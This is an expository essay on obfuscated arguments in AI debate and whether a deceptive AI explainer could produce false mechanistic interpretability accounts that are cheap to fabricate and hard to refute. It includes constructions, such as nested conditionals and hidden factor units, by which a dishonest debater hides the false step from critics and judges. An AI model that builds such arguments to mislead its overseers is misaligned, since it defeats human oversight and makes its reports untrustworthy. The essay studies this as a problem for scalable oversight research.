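# Obfuscated mechanistic explanations: is it cheaper to fabricate an account of a neural network than to refute it?

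## What is a mechanistic explanation, and what counts as refuting one?

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network describes which parts of the network produce a behaviour and what each part computes. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for such explanations, exists because nobody writes the inner workings of a modern AI model by hand. Engineers choose a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers (the weights) without recording what they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the tasks that call for an account of the internals even though producing one takes a lot of resources. These include finding intentions that a model's outputs don't reveal, and verifying that a model lacks some capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that it has one.

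Such jobs need the explanation to be true. Explaining is also slow work, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can take it over. An AI explainer can be mistaken or, in the worst case, deceptive. The worry about obfuscated mechanistic explanations is that a deceptive explainer could produce plausible but false accounts with little effort, while an honest critic could refute them only with great effort. The word "obfuscated" comes from experiments on debate, in which dishonest debaters used arguments whose faulty step neither side could find.

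### One small network

Most of this research studies transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. Its weights stay fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, change with every input. Its computing parts, or components, are attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at a single position. Each component reads from these lists and adds its output to them, so the final state is a sum of contributions, which is much of the reason researchers can hope to analyze a transformer part by part.

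Given the sequence A B C A B, a two-layer transformer with only attention heads predicts C. Barez and colleagues describe two kinds of head that together produce this prediction. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". At the second B, an induction head in the second layer gives the most weight to the position that carries "preceded by B" and raises the score of the token there, which is C.

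"Preceded by B" is a feature, which is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept and affects what the network does. One neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so a feature rarely corresponds to a single neuron, and researchers usually look for features as directions in the whole activation space. The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, which is a subgraph of the network's computation that someone claims produces a behaviour.

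An explanation can identify the right circuit and still describe it wrongly. Khan and colleagues point out that automated methods have become much better at locating circuits, but describing what the components do is still laborious. Suppose an explainer identifies the correct induction head but says that it copies whatever token stands two places back. This rule correctly predicts C after A B C A B, and it gives the right answer on every sequence that repeats a block of three. But after A B C D A B, the true account predicts C and the false one predicts D. That six-token sequence is a witness, a short piece of evidence that settles a claim once somebody has found it.

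### Removing a component, and swapping its activation

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring what happens. If M is a score of the output, such as how far the network scores C above other tokens, the component's effect is M in the normal run minus M in the altered run. The experimenter has to replace the removed value with another one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that setting activations to zero can cause disruptions that never occur in the working model. Many experimenters therefore use the component's average value, its value on some other input, or a constant that they optimise to do the least damage. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), results depend on this choice, the metric and the reference distribution, and papers often leave all three implicit.

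Patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the network. For the induction circuit, the clean run would use A B C A B, and the corrupt run would use A D C A B, which has no earlier B to match. The patched run would use A D C A B again, but with the previous-token head's output at the third position overwritten by its value from the clean run. If the prediction of C comes back, that activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching a corrupt activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. Experimenters usually report the share of the gap between the clean and corrupt scores that the patch closes. If the score is 4 on the clean run, 0 on the corrupt run and 3 after patching, the share is 0.75.

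Ablation and patching can give conflicting results for the same component even when both measurements are sound. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised model with redundant parts. If several components each carry enough signal to flip a decision, patching any one of them flips it, while removing any one of them changes nothing. An explainer can therefore call the same component decisive by reporting only the patching result, or dispensable by reporting only the ablation. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a pattern of results across interventions: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search. Real circuits rarely fit this pattern cleanly. Barez and colleagues estimate that the typical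 circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Heads and MLP blocks are large, and their activations mix many features. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that researchers train to separate these features. It turns an activation h, a list of d numbers, into a much longer list z in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from z. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the size of the entries in z. Each entry is a candidate feature, which a person or a language model names by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

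A sparse autoencoder describes the network's state at one point, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input. Both use a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Replacing every MLP block with a transcoder produces a replacement network that is easier to read than the original but only approximately equal to it. For a single prompt, researchers can make the match exact by freezing the attention patterns and adding error corrections. Without these adjustments, Barez and colleagues report, one 18-layer model and its replacement agreed on the most likely next token for only about half of the prompts. A critic may therefore have to check both whether the explanation is right about the replacement network and whether the original works the same way.

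### False, incomplete, or one of several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match, layer by layer, over a stated distribution of inputs. The two-places-back story gives perfect outputs on blocks of three, but it gives no role to the previous-token head. A critic could therefore refute it using only blocks of three, by ablating that head and showing that the network's prediction fails. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require that an explanation be falsifiable, since one that makes no specific predictions can't be refuted.

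An incomplete explanation is a different case. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined circuits found by hand and by automated methods, and most of them preserved the model's correct answers but not its errors. Showing this refutes the claim that a circuit explains the model's behaviour on the task, but the circuit may still explain how the model succeeds. An explainer confronted with a counterexample can always reply that it belongs to the part left unexplained. A critic can reject that reply only if the explainer had to say in advance which inputs the explanation covers and how accurate it is on them.

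A rival explanation does not by itself refute an account either. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models and found that circuits with different structures carried out the same computation, so two explainers could name different connections and both be right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a different case, in which two research teams explained the same model by mechanisms that contradict each other. At least one of those accounts must be wrong if a network has only one correct decomposition into parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists whether it does as an open question, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ideal explanation is unique.

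### Explainer, critic and judge

An explainer offers an explanation, a critic tries to refute it, and a judge, who is weaker than either, decides between them. In the debate experiments that *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes, both debaters read a source text and the judge sees only the transcript of their argument. A neural network need not be hidden from the judge, who can have a copy of the weights and repeat experiments exactly, but who lacks the time and skill to make sense of billions of numbers. In the natural setting, therefore, the explainer and critic inspect weights and activations at will, while the judge reads text and can rerun a few specified experiments. Results from debates over hidden texts carry over to this setting only in part, since *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports from earlier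 work that debate does not consistently beat asking the judge directly when nothing is hidden from the judge.

Access to a model's internals may also help a critic less than expected. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual test, an auditing game in which researchers train a model to conceal some behaviour and measure how much a tool helps an auditor uncover it. In one such test, *Activation Oracles* (2025) used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. That model matched or beat the best text-only methods on two of three tasks, so text-only methods remained competitive.

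"Refuting" an explanation can mean three things, and they come apart:

- **Showing that a flaw exists.** A critic tests the explanation on fresh inputs and finds that its predictions fail more often than they should. Something in it is wrong.
- **Locating the flaw.** The critic identifies the false statement, for instance "this head copies the token two places back".
- **Convincing the judge.** The critic gives the judge something that the judge can check, such as the input A B C D A B.

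All of this takes a minute when the account covers two heads. When it describes ten thousand components, a critic might be certain that some description is false without knowing which one. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has the same problem and, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), can do no better than guess where the dishonest claim lies. The critic may still persuade the judge without finding the false description, if the judge accepts a failed prediction as enough.

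Whether a judge catches a false explanation depends largely on whether the judge checks the network itself or only the explainer's version of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied AI critics and judges on reasoning and coding tasks. In 85–100% of the reviews that endorsed a false proposal, the critic had adopted the proposer's framing and checked the answer against it. A judge who tests the two-places-back explanation only on the explainer's examples, which are all blocks of three, will likewise accept it.

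### The costs, and what "hard" means

Fabrication effort is the work needed to produce a false explanation that passes a given test. Refutation effort is the work needed to convince the judge that a false explanation is false. Certification effort is the work needed to prove that a true explanation is true, to a stated accuracy. We can measure each in runs of the network, computing time or hours of expert labour, and the amounts change as methods improve. For example, ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, needs a separate run for every connection it tests, while a later approximation scores all connections with two forward passes and one backward pass.

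We therefore can't infer much about the long run from how much work fabrication and refutation take today. The important question is whether the work of refuting grows faster than the work of fabricating as models get larger. If refuting always takes ten times as much work, a judge can give the critic ten times the resources, but if the ratio keeps rising with the size of the network, no fixed advantage will be enough. The work needed to certify an explanation matters too, because if honest explainers are able to supply proofs, a judge can avoid the problem by rejecting any explanation that comes without one.

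Computational complexity theory describes how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with the size n of its input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if that number stays below some fixed power of n, such as n². For n = 100, n² is 10,000 steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP is the class in which every "yes" has short evidence that can be checked in polynomial time, however long it takes to find. In coNP, every "no" has such evidence. The conjecture that P is smaller than NP, so that some answers are easy to check but hard to find, remains unproven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that many regard it as the most fundamental conjecture in the field.

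Factoring is the standard example of a problem that is hard to solve but whose answer is easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trial division means trying 23 primes before reaching 89, while checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. The gap is much wider for larger numbers. About 600 people lent their computers to factor one 129-digit number, which took from September 1993 to April 1994. No one has found a polynomial-time factoring method for ordinary computers or proved that none exists. But fast tests can show that a number is composite without revealing any factor, so in arithmetic too, one can know that a flaw exists and still be far from locating it.

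Universal claims about networks, such as "this unit never fires", have the form of coNP problems. A single input that makes the unit fire refutes the claim, and running the network once is enough to check that input. If the claim is true, there may be no comparably short proof. Complexity classes describe the worst case, and it may be much easier to decide whether such a claim is true of a particular trained network.

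Factoring also provides a small model of how an explainer might deceive. Someone could multiply two large primes and falsely claim that the product has no prime factor below a certain bound, which they set just above the smaller prime. Making the claim takes one multiplication. To refute it, a critic has to find the smaller prime, which the judge can then check with one division. A judge could avoid being fooled by always demanding the list of primes, since anyone making a true claim of this kind about their own product could supply it. But whoever makes up the number knows its factors in advance, whereas an explainer normally receives a network that somebody else trained and may have to search as hard as any critic to find a falsehood that is difficult to expose.

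## How does an obfuscated argument defeat an honest critic?

The idea that a lie can be easy to build and hard to refute comes from research on debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose answers people cannot check for themselves. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested that two AI systems argue over a question before a human judge, who decides which one is rewarded. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they added that only experiments could show whether this is true in a given setting. Later experiments with human debaters revealed a kind of lie for which the claim seems to be false, even when the honest debater is as expert as the liar and knows that the conclusion is wrong.

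### What debate was supposed to achieve

Debate lets a judge settle a large question by checking one small part of it. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The rules require them to split the count, so they say there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The second number is right, so the honest debater challenges the first. The dishonest debater then splits the five into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. The honest debater challenges the second number, and the judge checks the five numbers from 6 to 10 and finds only one prime, 7.

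Doubling the range adds only one round. A debate over how many primes there are among all numbers of up to 300 binary digits takes about 300 rounds, and the judge does some addition and tests a single number. The honest debater has far more to do, because at every split they must know which of the two counts is wrong. The fastest counting method cited by Irving and colleagues needs roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n binary digits, or about 10⁴⁵ steps for n = 300. Irving and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power.

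On that assumption, they proved what a weak judge can learn from a debate, modelling the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. Working alone, this judge can answer questions in P. With one adviser who supplies evidence, it can answer questions in NP. With two debaters who take a polynomial number of turns, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The proof uses the alternation of statements and replies in a debate. One side can force a win if it has an opening statement such that, for every reply, it has a further statement, and so on until the judge's final check comes out in its favour. Every problem in PSPACE can be written as a question of this form. A typical example is deciding who wins a board game with a limited number of turns.

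The proposal's one completed experiment used a much smaller problem. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the players chose the six. The players could see the whole image and search thousands of continuations before each move, so they were fairly close to the theorem's unlimited debaters.

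Irving and colleagues also imagined a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The critic starts by naming a lemma on page 1729 as the first mistake, and the debate narrows until the judge has a single inference to check. A critic who knows that the theorem is false, but not where the proof goes wrong, can't name that lemma.

### Debates between people about physics

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes tests of debate with people at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Most of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose short problems need little mathematics but mislead most readers. One problem is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. One debater defended the right answer and stayed honest throughout,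 while the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges without the debaters' expertise to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

Free-form debates failed this test, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would steer away from the weak part of the argument by pretending not to understand a question or answering it with another question. The team therefore made both sides break their arguments into short claims, and each new round took up just one claim, as in the prime-counting game.

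Breaking up the argument exposed a second problem, ambiguity. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning made the challenged step true, and the character limit left the honest debater too little room to explain the trick.

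The remedy was cross-examination, in which the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent what a word in the claim means. The copy is taken from the moment the opponent made the claim, so it doesn't know which step was later attacked and can't tailor its answer. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. If they all give the same answer, the word has one meaning, and the honest debater attacks whichever step is false on that meaning. Because people can't be copied as easily as AI systems, the team used approximations, such as going back to an earlier round whenever an answer was surprising.

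Cross-examination also expanded the class of problems that debate can decide in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, the class in which every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in exponential time, even if the evidence is exponentially long. The gain comes from computations whose intermediate states are too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater can be vague about such a state, but their copies must give a definite value for any single bit they are asked about. Both results assume that the debaters can do unlimited computation.

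The team then ran into a problem that cross-examination didn't solve. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater she could argue that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster (Bernoulli's principle), that the pressure must therefore be higher in one pipe, and that higher pressure makes the water go further. As the honest debater she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault, even though she had written the argument herself and nothing in it was hidden from her.

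A judge might still have sided with her, since the point about perpetual motion is simple and persuasive. Barnes and colleagues did not want to depend on that, because a judge who has to weigh two large arguments in a field they don't understand is likely to do badly. They wanted the judge to decide just one very small claim instead.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that dishonest debaters can often build arguments like the one about the pipes, and that they had no fix. They call an argument obfuscated if it fits the following description:

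- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of false steps makes the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that no simple way of going through it is likely to turn up a false step.
- Neither debater knows where the false steps are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being false.

This matters because a true argument can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest critic can then say of it exactly what an honest critic says of a false one, that there is a mistake somewhere but they can't say where. The honest debater could try to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a mistake if there were one, so that failing to point to one counts as evidence for the argument. Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why this may not work. The opponent might have missed a mistake, the honest debater may not know whether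 the opponent would have found one, or the debater may know this only from long experience with similar problems, which they can't put into an argument for a layperson.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody had found at the time. The debaters argue about whether it can be factored. The honest debater runs a primality test that shows the number is composite, and proves that the test is sound. Such tests rest on theorems like Fermat's, by which 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any odd prime p. Since 2⁹⁰ leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 91, 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The honest argument has two main steps: the theorem is true, and it implies that any number that fails the test is composite.

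The dishonest debater picks a number X and replies that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. They choose X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two statements are equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but can't tell which. Someone who could always identify a false statement could factor RSA-2048. Its smaller prime factor is less than 2¹⁰²⁴, so each right answer would halve the range that contains it, and about 1,024 right answers would leave a single number. The honest debater therefore has to guess at every split. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the proof of the primality test is wrong and that they don't know which.

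The two arguments nevertheless differ in kind, as Barnes and Christiano admit. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that looking for a mistake in the proof of a primality test is much easier than looking for the factors of a 617-digit number, so finding no mistake is evidence only in the first case. A reader of their post asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof. The judge could do this for Fermat's theorem, since its proof fits on a page. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice. They rely on the physics debates to support their claim that obfuscated arguments can pass for honest ones, and they point out that mathematicians have believed some faulty proofs for years.

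### How to build one

A construction in formal logic shows how little work the dishonest side needs to do. To defend a false claim F, it chooses a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, the conditional is false when A is true and true when A is false, so exactly one of the two assertions is false. The dishonest side then defends each assertion with another pair, using a new statement B for the first and C for the second. The claim "A", for example, becomes "if B, then A" together with "if 'if B, then A', then A". Exactly one of the resulting four assertions is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

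Each further round doubles the number of assertions and leaves one of them false, so there are 1,024 assertions after ten rounds and 1,048,576 after twenty. A debate follows only one branch, so the dishonest debater needs only twenty statements for twenty rounds, while a critic who picks branches at random has less than one chance in a million of reaching the false assertion. The work of fabricating the argument grows with the number of rounds, but the work of searching for the flaw doubles with each round.

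A judge would easily notice the trick if the statements were arbitrary, since they have no reason to believe that a claim about icebergs follows from an unrelated fact. Barnes and Christiano therefore describe a method for ordinary debates that puts conditions on the subclaims. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. It should be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it, and sound like something an honest debater would bring up. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something that happens to be true or has gathered so many false but relevant assumptions that almost any conclusion follows from them.

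Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and they published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no way to find the flaw in any of these examples without reading every step, and at the early branches it was unclear which half contained it. They were less sure that the method helps a dishonest debater in free-form debates, where a debater has many cruder ways to confuse a judge.

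### Why the judge can't tell the difference

Whether the argument is true or false, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it probably contains no serious mistake, and another who says it probably does. Any step the judge checks is correct if the argument is true, and almost always correct even if it is false.

Length and dependence on every step may not distinguish false arguments from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano tested this by writing out parts of two honest arguments in the same format. One already had around 30 nodes (claims and subclaims) with less than half of it expanded. In the steps where it ended, the largest disagreement between the two sides was a probability of about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. The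 other argument had more than 20 nodes, with only one branch expanded to its end. It also had a node on which the honest debater would probably have lost, and would have had to go back and rebuild that part of the argument.

Small doubts add up in arguments like these. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 60 independent steps, and the conclusion needs all of them, the judge should be only about 55% sure of the conclusion. A dishonest critic can therefore cast serious doubt on a true argument by raising just a 1% doubt about each step.

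The judge also can't go by whether the argument reflects how the debater reached the conclusion. A physicist may see the answer to the ice cube problem at once, using concepts and shortcuts they trust from experience. A layperson can't check those, so the physicist has to construct a longer argument from simpler steps, and that argument may have little to do with why they believe the answer. For the same reason, the physicist's intuition may not help them find the false step in someone else's long argument.

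### Small arguments and robust arguments

Random checks are more likely to find a false step when more of the steps are false. Suppose a judge checks 50 different steps, chosen at random, in an argument of 1,000. If one step is false, the judge has a 5% chance of finding it. If 100 are false, each check has about a 90% chance of missing them, so the chance that all 50 miss is about 0.9⁵⁰, or half a percent. For a 95% chance of finding a false step, the judge needs 950 checks if one step is false and about 30 if 100 are.

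The difficulty of finding an error depends as much on the argument's size as on the number of errors. If one step in a million is false, a 95% chance of finding it takes 950,000 random checks, so debate has no advantage over reading nearly the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, unless debaters can reliably find flaws, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to catch a single false step, or so robust that its conclusion fails only when many steps are false. An average over thousands of measurements is robust in this sense because one wrong measurement hardly changes it, whereas one false lemma can invalidate a mathematical proof.

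The writeup of the earlier experiments describes a version of the prime-counting game in which even several errors don't help the critic much. The debaters can count primes exactly over short intervals, but over longer ones they have only a rule of thumb that is right on average. They know the true total, and the dishonest debater claims a slightly higher one. At each split, the dishonest debater uses the rule of thumb to estimate the count in each half and divides the remaining excess evenly between them. Suppose the claimed total is 8 too high and the range contains 1,024 short intervals, so the debate lasts ten rounds. Roughly eight of the intervals end up with a count that is wrong by one. An honest debater who has to choose at random reaches one of them about 8 times in 1,024, or 0.8% of the time, while one who could count over any range would always reach one.

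### Why the theoretical ceiling drops to MA

Real debaters, whether people or AI systems, can do only a limited amount of computation. The original debate framework assumes that the honest side can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) also identify this as its weakness in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that the assumption was harmless, because a capable model might have clever internal representations of problems that are exponentially large when written out for a human, and could write out just the parts the judge needed to see.

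Barnes and Christiano came to think that this was too optimistic. If the honest debater can do only a polynomial amount of work, they argue, the judge can trust only conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify. This lowers the limit on what debate can decide from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time judge can check using coin tosses, with a small chance of error. MA is close to NP. The RSA example shows why the limit drops. Debate was supposed to do better than spot checks because the honest debater would lead the judge straight to the error. When the honest debater has to guess where the error is, the judge learns no more from following the debate than from following a random branch. If there is enough computing power to check the whole argument, they add, the debaters may as well write it out in full and have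 a model trained to imitate a human checker read every step.

Barnes and Christiano use complexity classes only as an analogy, but they think the same limit caused serious trouble in the human debates. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not, in any reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson can verify step by step. Debate may still let people verify arguments that are too large for them to understand unaided, as long as those arguments are small compared with the computation used to train the debaters.

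### Why better rules of debate did not help

Cross-examination works by forcing a dishonest debater to commit to one version of the argument. This exposes a debater who keeps changing what a term means, but a debater with an obfuscated argument can commit to every detail. If ten copies of that debater are asked whether RSA-2048 has a prime factor below X, all ten will say no. The honest debater then knows every claim in the argument but still doesn't know which one to attack. The copies can't reveal where the flaw is because the original debater doesn't know either. The NEXP result gets around this only by giving the honest debater unlimited computing power.

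Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring so that debaters state probabilities and earn points for accuracy. This gives the honest debater an edge, but a tiny one when the argument is obfuscated. Suppose one step in 1,000 is false, the honest debater gives every step a probability of 99.9%, the dishonest debater gives every step 99.99%, and the judge checks one step at random. With logarithmic scoring, the honest debater scores about 0.0009 points lower than the dishonest one if the checked step is true, and about 2.3 points higher if it is false. On average, the honest debater leads by 0.0014 points. But the dishonest debater scores slightly higher in 999 debates out of 1,000, so the advantage of honesty would show up only over many thousands of debates.

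A reader of the post suggested another remedy, in which the honest debater starts a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The authors agreed that this was the obvious next step, but they worried that an expert's suspicion often rests on a feeling, gained from solving many problems, that one approach makes things messy and another keeps them clean. Debate is poorly suited to defending that kind of knowledge because it works by breaking reasoning into steps.

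### How strong the evidence is

The same reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the published physics arguments. The authors replied that they had not tested this systematically and would be excited for somebody to do it. A fresh physicist might have found the false step in the iceberg argument in an afternoon, in which case the argument would have defeated one particular opponent rather than experts in general. The post gives a handful of worked examples and no success rate, and the people who built the arguments also judged whether they were obfuscated. But the authors noted that people are not naturally good at this strategy and that AI systems might be better at it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take the experiments seriously because obfuscation emerged in them naturally, so training might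 well lead AI debaters to it too.

A judge who can't tell a true argument from an obfuscated one doesn't have to believe either. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had judges state probabilities so that they could express low confidence when a debate taught them nothing useful. On this view, debate should remain useful as long as judges are not confidently wrong, and in the worst case they could decide only the debates in which one side has proved its point. Irving and colleagues had also wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. Either policy would stop an obfuscated argument from winning, but it would also keep judges from accepting true conclusions that rest on a long and fragile argument. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified any other way.

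## Can a mechanistic explanation be an obfuscated argument?

Barnes and Christiano found obfuscated arguments in debates about physics, and their definition doesn't mention neural networks. The idea that an account of a network could be obfuscated in the same way is an inference from two literatures that each come close to it, one on debate and one on telling a network's mechanisms apart. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, suggests that a debate could clarify whether an interpretability hypothesis is correct, an idea it credits to Bowman. If judges did use debate for this, the kind of obfuscation found in physics debates might work there too. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, has asked whether interpretability could fail because no efficient method can tell two mechanisms apart.

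### An explanation as a tree of claims

The transfer from arguments to explanations needs four premises. The first is that an explanation breaks up into claims, as an argument does. For example, the induction circuit explanation is that the network predicts C after A B C A B because two heads copy it there. This rests on claims about what the previous-token head writes and what the induction head reads, and on the claim that nothing else in the network matters for the prediction. Each of these claims breaks up further. The one about the previous-token head divides into claims about where it attends and what it copies, and those divide into claims about weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points out that biologists explain mechanisms by other mechanisms nested inside them. A neuron firing is a simple activity at one level and a matter of ion channels opening at the next.

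The second premise is that one false claim can invalidate the conclusion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to be a causal chain from input to output with no unexplained gaps, so a single broken link invalidates the explanation. How much one error matters depends on what the judge wants to know. The conclusion that a model never sends a password to a stranger is false if one component sends it on one input. But the conclusion that two heads account for most of a score can still be true when many lower-level claims are wrong.

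Third, some claims are universal, so the critic can't test every case. "Nothing else matters" is a claim about every component outside the circuit. The critic could remove all of those components at once and check whether the prediction changes, but it would also stay the same if two of them pushed equally hard in opposite directions. Removing components one at a time would expose that pair, but would miss two components that can each replace the other. With 1,000 components outside the circuit, there are 499,500 pairs and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets to test, and the result may differ from one input to the next.

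The last premise, that both sides know the conclusion is false but neither can find the false claim, is the hardest to transfer to mechanistic explanations. People usually learn that an explanation is wrong by watching it fail on some input, and that input also helps them find the fault. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that observations of a network are exact, that experiments on it are perfectly reproducible, and that researchers can intervene at any point. A critic with a failing input can therefore run the network on it, check the components in order, and stop at the first one that doesn't do what the explanation predicts. For ten thousand components, that takes one run and at most ten thousand comparisons, which a computer can make. An explanation is obfuscated in the full sense only if people can know it is false without having an input on which it fails.

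### A unit that fires only on the factors of N

A thought experiment shows what such an explanation could look like. Suppose a network reads two whole numbers, each with up to as many digits as a large composite number N. One of its units fires only when both numbers are greater than 1 and their product is exactly N. The explainer says that this unit never fires. That is false, but any input that disproves it is a factorisation of N.

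If N is 8,633, the network reads two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible inputs, and only two of them, 89 with 97 and 97 with 89, make the unit fire. A computer can try them all. If N is RSA-2048, there are about 10¹²³⁴ inputs, and still only two make the unit fire. Building the unit is much easier than trying them all. Each number has 2,048 binary digits, so long multiplication requires about 4.2 million single-digit products, each of which one unit can compute, plus the additions to combine them.

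The explainer can also split the false claim into a tree of smaller claims, as in the debate about RSA-2048. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about debate and complexity theory, describes the same trick with many intervals instead of two. For the network, the explanation would consist of, say, a thousand claims of the form "the unit never fires when the first number lies in this interval". At most two are false, and unless the explainer chose N, neither side knows which.

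But the critic can refute the explanation without finding the failing input. If they read the weights and recognise a multiplication followed by a comparison with N, they can run a primality test, which quickly shows that N is composite. N is therefore the product of two smaller numbers greater than 1, both of which fit into the network's input, so some input must make the unit fire. This means the thousand claims can't all be true, and the judge can repeat the test and reject the explanation without anyone finding the false interval.

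The reply works only if the critic recognises the multiplication. The network's builder could make this difficult, without changing the network's outputs, by shuffling its units or replacing each with several that add up to it. The critic would then have to find the multiplication among millions of unlabelled weights and convince the judge that the unit compares a product with N. That is also a claim about every input, but the judge can check it by following the steps of the multiplication instead of testing each input.

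### When there is no short proof

If we change the unit slightly, so that it fires only when the first number is also below some bound, the primality test is no longer enough for the critic. The test doesn't show whether N has a factor that small, so the critic would have to find one. However, the critic in this version doesn't know that the explanation is false, so this isn't the problem that Barnes and Christiano described.

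When an explanation's falsehood is spread over many such claims, both sides can know that it is false even if neither has a short proof. A cryptographic hash function scrambles any input into a fixed-length string of bits. For a good one, nobody knows a faster way to get a chosen output than to try inputs one by one. Suppose a network reads 246-bit inputs and has 5,000 units, each with its own label. A unit fires only if hashing its label together with the input gives 256 zeros. Each of the 2²⁴⁶ inputs has one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of producing the zeros, so any given unit has about one chance in 1,024 of ever firing.

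Now the explainer claims that each unit never fires. About five of the 5,000 claims should be false, and the probability that all 5,000 are true is below 1%. Both sides can calculate this, but neither can identify a false claim. Even the person who built the network couldn't, which makes this case worse than factoring, where the person who multiplies the primes knows them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly uses a hashing puzzle as an example of a problem in which even the person who sets it can't plant a solution.

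The critic can offer the judge an argument from averages, which treats the hash function's outputs as random. That should be enough for a judge who accepts probable reasoning, but a judge who accepts only a proof or a failing input will keep the false explanation. An honest explainer in the same position could say that a few of the units can probably fire and that nobody knows which. That statement takes little work to make and is very likely true.

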